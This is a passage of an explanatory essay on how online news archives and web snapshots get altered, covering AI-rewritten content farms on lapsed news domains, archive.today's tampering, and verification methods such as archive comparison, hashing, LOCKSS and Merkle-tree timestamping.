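Changing an old article is harder than faking a photograph in one respect, because it requires write access to the server that holds the text. With that access, the change is easy. The server sends each reader whatever text it holds at that moment, and the page need not show that it was different last year. People have gained this access by buying a website's address, by running the archive that stores the copies, and by breaking in.

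### New owners of old addresses

The Unofficial Apple Weblog, or TUAW, published news about Apple from 2004 until its owner, AOL, closed it in 2015. In 2024 Yahoo sold the site's address, but not its old articles, to Web Orange Limited, a Hong Kong company. Engadget's *Apple blog TUAW returns as an AI content farm* (2024) reports that, according to the relaunched site's "about" page, its team rewrote the articles from copies at the Internet Archive and updated them to "modern standards and relevance".

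This produced a second TUAW archive at the original address, with reworded articles under the names of former staff. Christina Warren, who wrote for TUAW in her early twenties, said her name was on more than 1,500 articles, next to an AI-generated portrait of somebody else. Some were dated 2004, three years before she joined.

Web Orange did not say whether it had used AI to rewrite the articles. 404 Media's *A Beloved Tech Blog Is Now Publishing AI Articles* reports that the company ran the old articles through a summarisation tool. The relaunched site also carried new posts, many nearly identical to stories on other Apple news sites. AppleInsider's *Ad agency zombifies TUAW with AI copy* found clear AI errors on the site and phrases lifted word for word from AppleInsider.

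The scheme lasted about a week before Warren complained in public. Reporters could easily check her complaint by comparing the rewritten pages with the originals, many of which were still on Engadget, which Yahoo also owns. Web Orange could not alter the copies at Engadget or the Internet Archive, so 404 Media goes too far when it writes that the tool "destroyed" the writers' original work. But Web Orange controlled what readers found at the old address, and a reader who didn't know about the sale had no reason to look for another copy.

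A newspaper's web address can change hands in the same way. The *Ashland Daily Tidings* in Oregon, founded in 1876, closed in January 2023. Its address lapsed, and someone took it over almost at once. Haas (2024), in *AI slop is already invading Oregon's local journalism*, investigated the revived site and its eight supposed reporters. One, Joe Minihane, is a British journalist who had been to Oregon once, on holiday. The operators used AI to reword current stories from other local outlets, but Haas reports no changes to the paper's old articles.

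Bert Etling, a former editor of the *Tidings* who now runs a rival site, noticed the revival soon after it began because his reporters kept recognising their own work. The site was still publishing when Haas's investigation came out in December 2024. Its operators said that Difference Media, a Texas company founded to promote Christian music, had bought the paper in 2021, but an official there told Haas that the company owned no newspapers. Lawyers for the last real owner thought the people responsible were abroad, probably in China, and might be impossible to find.

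Older issues of the *Tidings* are fairly safe. The Library of Congress has put issues from as far back as 1912 online, and the new holder of the web address has no control over them. Articles that appeared only on the paper's website are much less protected.

In these cases the clearest stealth edits, meaning changes made without telling readers, came after reporters started asking questions. According to Futurism, the byline "Christina Warren" became "Christina", and later "Mary Brown", when 404 Media contacted Web Orange. While Haas was tracking down the eight *Tidings* reporters, more than half of them disappeared from the staff page, and other names replaced theirs on stories that were already online. WLRN (2026), a public radio station in Miami, reports similar changes at the *South Florida Standard*, a sham local news site. After a real newsroom, the Florida Trib, began to ask about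 the site's journalists, its administrators altered the contents and removed staff biographies, then took the whole site down. Earlier versions survive at the Internet Archive, so readers can check the Trib's account of what the site contained.

### False bylines and missing articles

A group of local news sites around Philadelphia and in New Jersey looks at first like another case like TUAW. Binswanger and Comber-Wilen (2026) followed the sites for months for *Are AI bots running these Philadelphia and New Jersey news sites?*, their report for the Philadelphia news site Billy Penn. One of the sites, centraljersey.com, has been the website of several print newspapers, including the *Princeton Packet*, founded in 1786.

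Steven Bassin, a sports reporter who left almost four years ago, found his name on an October 2026 story about Lionel Messi. Ken Downey Jr., who left nearly seven years ago, found a mostly accurate biography of himself beside a photograph of a stranger with similar glasses. The site's portrait of Mark Rosman, an older white man, shows a younger Black man. Andrew Martins had written nothing for the papers since 2018, but his name was on a report of a stock-market fall dated 30 July 2026, more than three months before the investigation appeared.

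These are all new stories with false bylines. None of the reporters describes finding changed text in an old article, so the evidence so far is of fabrication rather than retroactive editing. The use of AI is reasonably suspected but not confirmed.

Martins had won four awards from the New Jersey Press Association, but none of the winning articles was on the site. "Most of my work is gone," he told Binswanger and Comber-Wilen, calling this a disservice to the communities whose history the work was supposed to record. Nobody has established why the articles are missing. The loss may have been accidental, since websites often lose old pages when they move to new software. The newspapers also appeared in print, so libraries may well hold copies, but anyone who searches only the web will find the invented stock-market report and not the award-winning articles.

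Martins knew what was missing, but a resident searching for a 2016 council meeting would find nothing and might conclude that no reporter had attended.

### A web archive that changed its own copies

So far, people have used stored copies to expose changes to pages. But in February 2026, Wikipedia's editors found that the operator of a large web archive had altered copies in its own archive.

Archive.today saves a dated copy of a page, called a snapshot, when a user asks for one. By 2021 it held about 500 million pages. It has no connection with the Internet Archive, and its operator is anonymous. Jani Patokallio, who writes the blog Gyrovague, investigated the service in August 2023 and concluded that one person ran it, a Russian with access to Europe. He wrote that the service was appealing because website owners could easily have their pages removed from the Internet Archive's Wayback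 Machine, even retroactively, whereas archive.today gave them no such option and deleted pages only in a few exceptional cases.

More than two years later the operator asked Patokallio to take the post down for a few months, but the email went to his spam folder. According to his account in Gyrovague's *archive.yesterday*, from about 11 January 2026 archive.today's "prove you are human" page used visitors' browsers to attack his blog without their knowledge. While the page was open, its code made the browser send the blog a search request about three times a second, in an attempt to overwhelm it. On 7 February Wikipedia's volunteer editors opened a formal discussion about whether to keep sending readers to such a site.

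They were still arguing when the altered snapshots came to light on 18 February, according to Mitchsavl (2026) in *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content*, a report in Wikipedia's community newspaper. The operator had apparently replaced the name "Nora", an alias used in the emails to Patokallio, with Patokallio's own name. The alias now seems to have been taken from a real person who had once asked the archive to remove something. Tom's Hardware's *Wikipedia officially blacklists all links to Archive Today over bizarre DDOS attack* explains that the change made comments by "Nora" in snapshots of somebody else's blog post look like comments by Patokallio.

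Accounts differ on how many pages were altered. Tom's Hardware mentions one blog post, while Gyrovague refers to a series of archived articles that had nothing to do with him. The operator soon changed the name back, but by then an editor had posted links in the discussion to saved copies of the altered pages.

The date of the change is unclear. If the January quarrel prompted it, editors caught it within about six weeks, whereas Soviet retouching took decades to expose. But this case drew unusual attention, since more than 200 editors discussed the website and the altered name belonged to the man at the centre of the discussion. A changed name in a snapshot that nobody was arguing about could have gone unnoticed for years.

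The operator did not need AI for any of this. Swapping one name for another is a find-and-replace, which word processors could do in the 1980s. The swap also required permission to write to the stored files, which the operator had and a language model could not have supplied. AI did come into the quarrel in other ways. Patokallio had Google's Gemini write his answer to a privacy complaint, and "Nora" threatened in one email to attach his name to AI pornography.

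According to its own technical description, the service kept three copies of all text across two data centres. This protects against a failed disk, but the operator controls all three copies and could still change the text.

### One altered name and 500 million pages

On 20 February, the English Wikipedia's editors decided to ban new links to archive.today and remove the old ones. There were about 695,000 of these links on some 400,000 pages, according to heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links*. Most had started as citations of a live web page, and an editor added a snapshot when the original vanished. Editors could replace each link with the original page if it was still online, a snapshot in another archive, or a different source, such as a printed one. Tom's Hardware gives an estimate that 15 per cent of the links had no replacement, which would be about 100,000.

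That is a lot to give up over a few altered pages, and some editors thought it absurd. One of them, VampaVampa, asked in the comments on Mitchsavl's report how anyone knew that the operator was willing to tamper with the archive "beyond the single case". VampaVampa also thought the decision was too hasty. It came two days after the evidence by Mitchsavl's dates, and just over seven hours after it by VampaVampa's count. A reader of Tom's Hardware said they trusted that 99.999999 per cent of the archive's pages were authentic, which, taken literally, allows for five altered pages in 500 million.

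The figure may be roughly right as an average, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular page can be trusted, because an operator does not alter pages at random. A snapshot of a 2014 football report is almost certainly sound, but readers can't be as confident in one that mentions Patokallio or covers another subject the operator feels strongly about. Outsiders can't list those subjects because the operator is anonymous.

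Mitchsavl similarly answered that a person who had altered snapshots in one dispute might do so in another, or use an automated tool to change large parts of the archive. Wikipedia had already banned archive.today in 2013, after its owner used an unapproved bot to add links to it, and editors didn't lift the ban until 2016. Another reader of Tom's Hardware asked what anyone should do if archive.today and the Internet Archive held different versions of a page. If people should always believe the Internet Archive, the archive.today copy adds nothing, and if archive.today has the only copy, they have nothing to compare it with.

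The defenders had a good reply to this last point. Even a doubtful snapshot can contain a name, date or headline that leads to a better copy elsewhere, so a researcher hunting for a lost page would be foolish to ignore it. But an encyclopedia links to snapshots so that readers can check that the source supports the claim, and most readers will not look for a second copy.

Before the tampering came out, several editors had proposed, as a compromise, copying the archive.today snapshots to Wikipedia's own platform and dropping the links. This would have saved the roughly 100,000 irreplaceable citations and put the copies out of the operator's reach, but any changes the operator had already made would have been copied too.

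Events after VampaVampa wrote in March favoured the sceptics. Around 11 June, according to Gyrovague, archive.today began redirecting readers who arrived from Wikipedia to the website of the *Tehran Times*, an Iranian newspaper. An anonymous user, whom Patokallio suspected of being the operator, then threatened to delete every page that Wikipedia linked to. On 15 June Wikipedia extended its ban to all languages. These events show an operator using control over the archive against an opponent in a second dispute, though they don't prove that anyone altered more snapshots.

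### Breaking into working news sites

An outsider can try to break into a real newspaper's website. In July 2020 the security firm Mandiant published a report on a campaign it named Ghostwriter, which had been running since at least March 2017. The campaign targeted readers in Lithuania, Latvia and Poland with stories hostile to NATO and its troops there. Mandiant judged with moderate confidence that the incidents were part of one campaign, which it described as aligned with Russian security interests.

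The planted material included false news articles, invented quotations and forged correspondence, such as a letter supposedly from Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's secretary general. Some of it went out in emails with forged sender addresses and some appeared on genuine news sites. The attackers seem to have obtained passwords for the software journalists use to write and publish. Threatpost reports that researchers believed the attackers had replaced existing articles instead of adding new ones. A false story that replaced an old article would keep the old article's web address, and perhaps its date. But Mandiant had not confirmed the break-ins itself and relied on reports from governments and news outlets in the countries concerned.

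The attackers do not seem to have expected their stories to last. WIRED's *Hackers Broke Into Real News Sites to Plant Fake Stories* describes a rush to spread each one on social media before the newspaper took it down. Staff at a working newsroom know what they published, so once they regain control they can remove or restore an article and tell readers that the story was false. The forged letter had a similar weakness, because its supposed author was alive and in office and could deny writing it.

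Such denials limit the damage to the permanent record, though they may come too late for people who saw the story on the first day. The campaign also continued despite them. Mandiant's *Ghostwriter Update* reports more than twenty further incidents, including five between October 2020 and January 2021 in which the attackers took over Polish officials' social media accounts.

Ghostwriter began years before chatbots that could write a passable news story were widely used. Its operators needed only a handful of propaganda articles and could write them themselves. The hard part, as with archive.today, was gaining access.

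### What AI adds

Web Orange paid for its access to TUAW's address, and AI was useful only afterwards, for the volume of work. (AI that helps people break into computers could provide access too, but that is a different ability from writing.)

Language models greatly reduce the work of rewriting an archive. Suppose a local newspaper has 50,000 articles online and a person needs half an hour to reword each one. The whole archive would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work. At a cent an article, a plausible price for a short text, a language model would do it for $500.

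AI could also make a false version more consistent. A politician who controls that newspaper might want to remove a bribery case from its archive. Deleting the main report would be easy, but the case would also appear in readers' letters, in a profile written before the next election, and in a passing reference to "the trouble over the quarry contract" that does not mention the politician. A find-and-replace would miss that last reference, but a language model could read all 50,000 articles, find the indirect references and rewrite each passage in the newspaper's style. Leftover references like these are one way historians detect a doctored record, and there would be fewer of them.

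Rewording an entire archive can hide the one change that matters. Anyone who compares an altered archive.today snapshot with an older copy sees a single different name. If someone has paraphrased the whole archive, every sentence differs from the original, so a comparison no longer singles out a falsified sentence about a bribe, for example. The comparison still shows that the text is not the original, and a reader who has the older copy can use that instead.

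None of the cases above involved careful rewriting of this sort. Web Orange came closest, but it credited Warren with articles from before she joined. Its apparent motive, as with the *Tidings*, was advertising money. People who want clicks have little reason to care what an old article says or whether the new version is consistent with it, but they can still damage the record.

Generative AI has probably done more to raise the value of a lapsed web address than to make one easier to get. Lapsed addresses were always cheap, but they were worth little to a buyer who had to pay writers to fill the site. Dupré, a journalist at Futurism, reports that one person needed only a $10 address, a few AI tools and less than 20 minutes to make a fake news site. At that price, almost any defunct newspaper with a recognisable name is worth taking over. TUAW had well-known former writers, and a company with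 an interest in the subject still held the originals, but a small-town paper that closed ten years ago may have neither.

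## What do screenshots and archived copies prove?

The changes at TUAW and archive.today were discovered because somebody else had an older copy. The easiest way for an ordinary reader to keep a copy of something online is to take a screenshot, but a fake screenshot is nearly as easy to make as a real one.

People can fake a screenshot of a tweet without AI. The website Tweetgen makes a picture of a post on Twitter, now called X, with whatever name, text, date and number of likes the user enters. A person can also change the words on a real page in the browser before taking the screenshot. The image itself is then unedited, so a forensic detector has nothing to find. *Web Archives for Verifying Attribution in Twitter Screenshots* (Zaki, Nelson and Weigle, 2025) gives the example of a fake tweet in which Ted Cruz, a US senator from Texas, appears to say he'll believe in climate change when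 Texas freezes over. Users retweeted one copy of the picture more than 14,000 times.

People share screenshots for good reasons too. Facebook shows little more than the address of a linked tweet, so a screenshot is a convenient way to show the tweet there. Other people take screenshots because they expect the author to delete the post. The British royal family's account once misspelled the name of Princess Eugenie's fiancé and replaced the tweet with a corrected one, but screenshots of the first were already circulating. In *Why People Share Social Media Screenshots*, Zaki, Nelson and Weigle (2026) describe this as a transfer of custody from the author to a reader.

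A screenshot on someone else's phone is independent of the post's author, who cannot alter it. But the person who took it could have altered it, and other people usually know nothing about that person. A screenshot is more useful for finding other copies of the post, because it gives an account, a time and some words to search for. If the same post turns up somewhere that neither its author nor the person with the screenshot controls, nobody has to rely on the screenshot.

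### Looking for a deleted tweet

A tweet that is still online is easy to find with a search engine. To find deleted tweets, Zaki, Nelson and Weigle wrote software that searches the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of web page snapshots. The archive files pages by web address, but a screenshot of a tweet rarely includes the address. The software works around this in four steps.

1. It reads the account name, the time and the text from the picture.
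2. It asks the Wayback Machine for every saved tweet from that account, starting 26 hours before the time in the picture. The time depends on the time zone of whoever took the screenshot, and the clocks in the world's most distant time zones are 26 hours apart.
3. It discards tweets from outside that window. This is possible because each tweet's address contains a number that encodes when the author posted it.
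4. It compares the remaining tweets with the text in the picture and accepts the best match if at least 80 per cent of the text overlaps.

In May 2022 the American politician Pam Keith posted and then deleted a tweet about emergency contraception. The first search for it returned 16,950 archived pages. Limiting the dates reduced these to 378, and removing duplicates left 179, one of which was the missing tweet. Keith's claim in the tweet was false, but the search established only that she had posted it.

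A successful search is strong evidence, but most searches fail. The Wayback Machine held only 69 of the 1,571 different tweets in the test. The software found 64 of those 69 and made no false matches.

How much a failed search counts against a tweet depends on how much of the account the archive has saved. If an archive had saved 5 per cent of an account's real tweets, for example, a search would fail for 95 per cent of the real tweets and all the fake ones. A failure would then lower the probability that a tweet is real from 50 per cent to about 49. If the archive had saved 90 per cent of the real tweets, a failure would lower the probability from 50 per cent to about 9. Zaki and colleagues plan to include the frequency of archiving in a later version of their tool.

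### Old footage of Baghdad with a new caption

The same approach works for video if you search for a frame from it. On 17 June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, a TikTok account posted footage of a city under heavy bombardment, labelled on screen as the largest attack on Israel in history. The video had over 1.7 million views within a day.

Eurovision News Spotlight's *Footage from 2003 Baghdad bombing goes viral with claim it shows Israel* (2025) explains how fact-checkers identified the city. They ran stills from the video through an image search, which found a near match on a CNN page about the Iraq war. CNN's video player wasn't working, so they searched for other news footage from the period. They found a report from Baghdad on the YouTube channel of ITN, the British television news company, dated 21 March 2003, the day the heaviest American bombing began. Both videos show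 the same lit waterfront across a river, and several distinctive buildings match, including a large palace seen from the same angle.

The ITN report shows the same scene but is not the source of the TikTok clip. News crews often film from the same safe spot, so the clip may have come from another camera nearby. Its exact origin is uncertain, but the city and date are not. Separately, *Truth under attack as video falsely claimed to show Tel Aviv bombing* (Elmas, 2025) examined 2003 footage circulating on X and Facebook with the same false claim. That footage shows an explosion lighting up Baghdad's Victory Arch, which opened in 1989.

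Someone had therefore put a new caption on the TikTok video, but neither investigation reported any sign that AI had altered the pictures. Someone had also added a soundtrack of people screaming and sobbing. The speech did not sound like Arabic, and a Portuguese speaker thought it might be a dialect of Portuguese. Other TikTok users later put the same sound on AI-generated disaster videos. The fact-checkers did not find out where the sound came from.

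An AI detector would not have helped here, because even a perfect one would have correctly classified the pictures as genuine. Images of the 2003 bombing of Baghdad have been falsely captioned several times. Haag found them presented as Kyiv, and Eurovision News Spotlight's *Fact-Check Dispatch* reports that in June 2025 the German broadcaster DW traced parts of a video supposedly showing strikes on Iran to the same campaign.

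Older copies can expose AI-made videos as well. After American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites on the night of 21 to 22 June, a video of the supposed aftermath spread online. An image search found a copy from 18 June, which its creator had labelled as an AI video. But when a forger posts a newly generated video, there is no earlier copy to find, so investigators have to look for mistakes in the picture, such as an ambulance that drives through the scene twice.

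### How a web archive saves and shows a page

An archived snapshot of a web page is a reconstruction. Aturban, Klein and colleagues describe in *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web* how it is produced.

An archive collects pages with a crawler, a program that works through a list of web addresses. The crawler downloads each page, stores the files with the time of the download, and adds any new links to its list. Some archives save only the pages that users submit, and the Internet Archive has also accepted such requests since 2013.

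The date of a snapshot is when the page was downloaded, so it shows that the page existed by then, but it does not confirm any earlier date printed on the page. A 2024 snapshot of one of Web Orange's rewritten TUAW articles would show 2004 as the article's printed date, but it would be evidence only of what was at that address in 2024.

To show the page again, the archive has to assemble it. A typical page on a desktop computer takes about 76 downloads for text, pictures, style sheets and small programs called scripts, and the crawler often fetches these at different times. When a reader opens the snapshot, the archive's software takes the main text file and adds the copy of each other file that is closest to it in date. In one example from Aturban and colleagues, a logo was three minutes newer than the text around it, but the gap can be years. This hardly matters for a logo, but a news page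 could combine Monday's headline with Friday's photograph into a page that no reader ever saw.

The archive adds its own banner, changes links to point to archived pages, and lets old scripts run again in a modern browser. The stored files are whatever the website sent to the crawler. Many sites send different pages to phones, other countries or logged-in users, so even a perfect reconstruction may differ from what a particular reader saw at the time.

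### Changing what a snapshot shows

*Rewriting History*, a 2017 paper by Lerner, Kohno and Roesner, showed that outsiders could change how some snapshots in the Wayback Machine looked. These snapshots still loaded material from the live web when a reader opened them, so whoever controlled the address of that material could alter what the reader saw.

Lerner and colleagues used a 2011 snapshot of the Reuters news site for their demonstration. The original page had relied on another web address that nobody owned any more, so they bought it. For a short time, until they switched the attack off, everyone who opened the snapshot saw replacement text and pictures, which they had made deliberately implausible. They had not broken into the archive, and its stored files never changed.

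A large fraction of archived pages had at least one weakness of this sort, but in most cases only the owner of a particular web address could exploit it. Lerner and colleagues told the Internet Archive before they published. The Archive began instructing browsers not to load outside material into snapshots, which blocks many of the attacks. It also added a feature that lists the date of each file in a page, so an expert can notice, for example, a picture ten years newer than the article around it.

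Snapshots could still be changed after these fixes. In *The Power to Never Be Wrong*, Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues (2025) found that website owners who prepare their own pages in advance can later change the snapshots in seven of eight archives. They also found that a website can recognise an archive's crawler and send it a different page from the one readers get. Perma.cc, an archive run by Harvard's Library Innovation Lab, has since released a series of fixes, and the Internet Archive was discussing its own with the researchers.

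Only archive.today resisted later changes, because it keeps a page's finished appearance and removes the scripts. Its own operator still altered snapshots. Nelson and other researchers at Old Dominion University in Virginia had illustrated this risk in 2017 with a mock private archive called Michael's Evil Wayback. In *Difficulties in timestamping archived web pages* (Web Science and Digital Libraries Research Group, 2017), the mock archive saved a NASA page on carbon dioxide in July and displayed a falsified version in October.

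### One snapshot, many hashes

Archivists normally detect changes to a digital file by computing its hash and comparing it with an earlier one. Aturban and colleagues tested whether an outsider could check web archives this way. They chose 16,627 snapshots from 17 public archives and downloaded each one 39 times over 442 days. Each time they computed a single hash for the whole page, including its pictures and scripts. If nothing changed, all 39 hashes of a snapshot should have matched.

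The hashes did not all match for 88 per cent of the snapshots, and about one in six of those snapshots gave a different hash every time. The causes were mostly innocent: a banner with up-to-date information, a script that used a random number, or a picture that the archive had replaced with a copy closer in date to the snapshot.

A changed hash is almost no evidence of tampering. Even if every tampered snapshot produced one, so would 88 per cent of the untouched snapshots, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. An unchanged hash is more informative, but it only covers the period since the first download, so it cannot rule out earlier changes.

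An archive's stored files are more stable than the pages readers see. The Internet Archive publishes its own hashes, but the public usually can't download the stored files to check them. Many archives will supply a page without the banner and changed links, but Aturban and colleagues found that some modify even these "raw" copies. In most disputes, comparing only the disputed passage across several archives is more practical.

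### Joy Reid's blog

Joy Reid, a host on the American television channel MSNBC, wrote a blog in the 2000s. In December 2017 a Twitter user published homophobic passages from it, and Reid apologised. In April 2018 the same user published worse ones from the Wayback Machine. This time Reid said that an unknown outsider had manipulated the material.

According to the Internet Archive, Reid's lawyers had written in December to ask it to remove the blog. They said that someone had inserted fraudulent posts, but did not know whether on the original site or in the archive. The Internet Archive found no sign of tampering with its snapshots, noted that different organisations had saved some of the disputed posts on different dates, and refused the request. Reid's security consultant later told CNNMoney (2018) that Reid had never claimed the Wayback Machine was hacked. The consultant said that login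 details for the blog were available on the dark web, and that the false posts had suspicious formatting and times.

By then the public could no longer view the blog's old snapshots on the Wayback Machine in the normal way. Somebody had added an instruction to the live blog excluding the archive's crawler, which led the archive's software to hide the old snapshots automatically.

The Library of Congress did not follow such instructions. In *The Internet Archive Can't Preserve the Web's History by Itself*, Nelson describes a snapshot in the Library's archive from 11 January 2006 that contains three of the posts the lawyers had called fraudulent. This rules out the possibility that a hacker added those three posts to the blog or the Wayback Machine in 2017.

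A hacker could still have planted the posts on the blog in 2006. The newest post on the page is from 4:51 p.m., and the crawler arrived at 5:17. So either Reid, who sometimes posted more than ten times a day, had failed to notice false posts on her own blog, or an intruder had added and backdated them within those 26 minutes, without knowing that a crawler was coming. Nelson points out that something equally unlikely would have had to happen for every other disputed post, over several years.

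Reid's lawyers argued, plausibly, that the offensive posts showed no comments, whereas genuine ones would surely have caused an outcry. But the comment counts came from a separate script, whose data the archive had saved on 7 February, almost four weeks after it saved the page. The script displayed a zero when it had no data for a post. The zeros therefore came from how the archive reassembled the page, and nobody can now tell how many comments there were.

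The screenshots that started the affair were of limited use. Nelson examined about 50 and could at first date only a dozen. One screenshot joined the picture at the top of a post to text from its middle, which made an authentic post look doctored. The screenshots were valuable because they led people to the archived pages.

On 28 April, Reid said on air that she did not believe she had written the posts, but that her experts had been unable to prove manipulation (Fortune, 2018). The snapshots show that the posts were on her blog at the time, which made her explanation very hard to believe, although they cannot show who wrote them.

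### Three copies, or one copy three times

Nelson found five of the disputed posts in a second archive, at the Library of Congress, but he was cautious about how much this added to the evidence. The Internet Archive had probably crawled the pages for the library, according to Rhizome's *Web Archives' Photoshop Moment*. The two institutions had kept their own copies since 2006, so a later change to one would not have affected the other, but a mistake by the crawler would be in both.

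The difference this makes is easy to calculate. Suppose that each of three archives has a 1 per cent chance of holding an altered copy of a page without anybody noticing. If the three are independent, the chance that all of their copies are altered is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. The chance that all three contain the same false sentence is lower still. But if the second and third archives copied their page from the first, an alteration in the first is in all three. The chance is then about 1 per cent, ten thousand times higher, and the two extra copies have added almost nothing.

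The lower figure no longer holds if the archives are even slightly connected. If there is one chance in a thousand that all three took the page from the same altered source, the overall risk is about one in a thousand, however well each archive protects its files afterwards. A determined attacker also connects the risks, because somebody willing to break into one archive to change a page has good reason to try the others.

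Independent copies also help when they disagree. If two copies of a page differ, a reader knows that something is wrong but not which copy to believe. With three independent archives, the chance that two or more copies are altered is about 3 in 10,000, so a reader who trusts the majority will seldom be wrong.

### Libraries that compare their copies

LOCKSS, short for Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe, is a system from Stanford University's libraries that automates this comparison. Each participating library keeps its own copy of the same material, and the computers regularly check them against one another. *Attrition Defenses for a Peer-to-Peer Digital Preservation System* sets out the procedure:

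1. About every three months, a library's computer picks a random sample of the other libraries that hold the same material.
2. It sends them a newly generated random number.
3. Each library computes a hash from that number and its own copy together, and sends back the result as its vote.
4. The first library compares the votes with its own copy. If it loses by a landslide, for example by disagreeing with 80 per cent of the votes, it treats its copy as damaged and replaces it.

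The random number stops a library from sending back an old hash that it computed before its copy changed. When the votes are split between several versions, the system repairs nothing and alerts the staff, according to LOCKSS's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Hashes work here because the libraries compare stored files rather than reassembled pages.

To change an article throughout such a network, an attacker would have to alter most of the copies before the next round of votes corrected the first few, whereas Drewe needed to deceive only one archive at a time. But the vote can't detect a change that a publisher made before any library collected the article, because every library would hold the same altered version.

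Cost is the other limit. Libraries can afford to keep many copies of a journal, but few institutions could store even one more copy of the Wayback Machine's collection, which has now reached a trillion pages, according to Elbsides' *'We Have Always Been at War With Eastasia'* (2026). Most old web pages will be held by one archive or none, particularly as some publishers now block archives.

### Archived pages in court

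Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, anyone who offers a screenshot or archived page in an American federal court must produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what they claim it is. This standard is low and covers only authenticity. The other side can still argue that the page is inaccurate or that its contents are hearsay.

The usual evidence for an archived page is a statement from someone who knows how the archive works. In United States v. Gasperini, a 2018 hacking case, the federal appeals court in New York approved the use of screenshots from the Wayback Machine. The Internet Archive's office manager had explained to the jury how the archive saves pages and had compared the screenshots with its own copies. The Internet Archive also gives lawyers a standard written statement, which includes a warning that a snapshot's date applies to the main text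 file and not necessarily to the pictures.

A court may refuse to admit an archived snapshot without evidence that it is authentic. In Weinhoffer v. Davie Shoring (2022), the appeals court in New Orleans held that a judge was wrong to treat a Wayback Machine page as beyond reasonable dispute when nobody from the archive had vouched for it.

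## What does a cryptographic timestamp add?

A cryptographic timestamp proves that a file existed before a given date, without relying on the honesty of whoever kept the file. A web archive supplies both a snapshot and its date, so a reader who distrusts the archive has little reason to believe either. WS-DL's *Trusted Timestamping of Mementos* (2017) raises this problem even for archives whose pages American courts accept. The operator of archive.today changed a name in stored pages and could presumably have changed a date too.

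### What a hash proves

A hash is a short string used to check whether a file has changed. SHA-256, one of the most widely used hash functions, turns a file of any length into 64 letters and digits, and the same file always produces the same string. The Web Science and Digital Libraries Research Group (WS-DL) ran the code of NASA's carbon dioxide page through it and got a string beginning b87320c6. Changing one comma in that code would produce a completely different string.

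Nobody knows a practical way to construct a file that produces a given SHA-256 hash. Trying files at random would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, a number with 78 digits. A file that matches an old hash is therefore almost certainly identical to the one that originally produced the hash.

Suppose a historian prints the hash of a letter in a newspaper on 1 March 2027. Fifty years later, anyone who has the letter can hash it and compare the result with the hash printed in a library's copy of the newspaper. If they match, the letter existed by 1 March 2027, because nobody could have computed the hash without it. The newspaper's readers learn nothing about what the letter says. According to *TimeMark* (2026), a paper on dating AI-generated text, the idea goes back to Haber and Stornetta, who in 1991 proposed ways to prove that a digital document existed by a certain time without revealing its contents.

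### A tree of four documents

Printing a separate hash for every document would soon fill the newspaper. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs until only one is left. For example, a tree could combine the hashes of a letter, a photograph, a map and a diary.

1. Hash each document. Call the results A, B, C and D.
2. Write A and B end to end and hash the result, which gives AB. Do the same with C and D, which gives CD.
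3. Write AB and CD end to end and hash the result. This last hash is the root.

In symbols, with + for writing two hashes end to end:

AB = hash(A + B)
CD = hash(C + D)
root = hash(AB + CD)

The historian publishes only the root. To prove later that the map was in the tree, its owner needs the map and two hashes, D and AB. A sceptic hashes the map to get C, combines C with D to get CD, and combines AB with CD. If the result is the published root, the map was one of the four documents. The sceptic never sees the letter, the photograph or the diary. Someone with a different map would have to find other hashes that lead to the same root, which is as impractical as making a file to match an old hash.

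Doubling the number of documents adds only one hash to each proof. Four documents need two hashes, and a billion need thirty.

Nobody can compute the root until all the documents exist, so its publication date is the latest date any of them could have been created. The root doesn't show how much earlier they were created, so the map could have been a day old or four hundred years old when the root was published. It also doesn't show who drew the map or whether the coastline is right.

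### The Internet Archive's files in 2017

Timestamping services now often publish their roots in Bitcoin's blockchain, a public list of transactions with copies on computers worldwide. Users add transactions in blocks. Each block contains the hash of the one before it, and adding a block takes, by design, a lot of computing. To change an old entry, someone would have to redo this work for that block and every later one while everyone else kept adding more. Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* estimated in 2017 that redoing a single day's work would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars in energy, and that many users would notice.

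OpenTimestamps, a service by the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd, combines its users' hashes into Merkle trees and puts the roots into Bitcoin transactions. One transaction can cover an unlimited number of timestamps, so Todd can offer the service for free. In 2017 he timestamped the hashes of 750 million Internet Archive files with one root. The files included books, films, songs and software, but not yet the Wayback Machine's snapshots of web pages, according to Digital Journal's *Internet Archive 'carbon dated' using Bitcoin technology*.

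Changes to these files will be noticed only if someone checks, which qualifies Bitcoin Magazine's conclusion that nobody, including the Internet Archive, could now alter them without being noticed. Checking soon became difficult, because a reader needs about thirty other hashes from the tree to connect one of the files to the root, and the public page for looking them up went offline. In 2024 verpcr, a user of the social network Mastodon, pointed out that the page had been down for over five years. Todd replied that there had been no progress on working with the Internet Archive and that, as far as he understood, some people there refused to have anything to do with Bitcoin.

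Web pages are harder to timestamp than books or films, because a page's hash often changes when the page is reassembled, even if nobody has tampered with it. Timestamping the archive's stored files would avoid this, but outsiders usually can't download those files to check them. Aturban and colleagues describe several projects that store hashes of archived material in blockchains, but none was widely used by 2023.

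A timestamp from 2006 on the Library of Congress's stored copy of Joy Reid's blog would have ruled out later tampering at the library, without anyone having to trust its staff.

### Timestamping everything

A 2023 proposal called for timestamping all public content online as soon as possible, starting with a large archive. It assumes that tools for making fakes will improve faster than tools for detecting them. Without a timestamp, a photograph that turns up in 2050 could have been forged with 2050 software. If it has a timestamp from 2027, any forger had to use software available by then, and examiners can check it with 2050 detectors. Each month of delay gives forgers another month to add fakes made with better tools.

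The argument is sound, but better detectors can't recover traces that compression removed before the timestamp. It also explains why the 2017 files are valuable. Some may be forgeries, but nobody made them with a modern image generator. At the Sandbostel memorial, Kelzenberg applies the same reasoning as a rule of thumb for pictures from before 2023, and a timestamp could prove the date of a particular file.

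The storage would cost very little. The proposal put the Internet Archive's holdings at 780 billion items. A Merkle tree with n documents has n hashes at the bottom and n − 1 above them (four and three in the example), so the whole tree contains almost 2n hashes. At 32 bytes for each hash, that is 64 bytes per item:

780 billion × 64 bytes ≈ 50 terabytes

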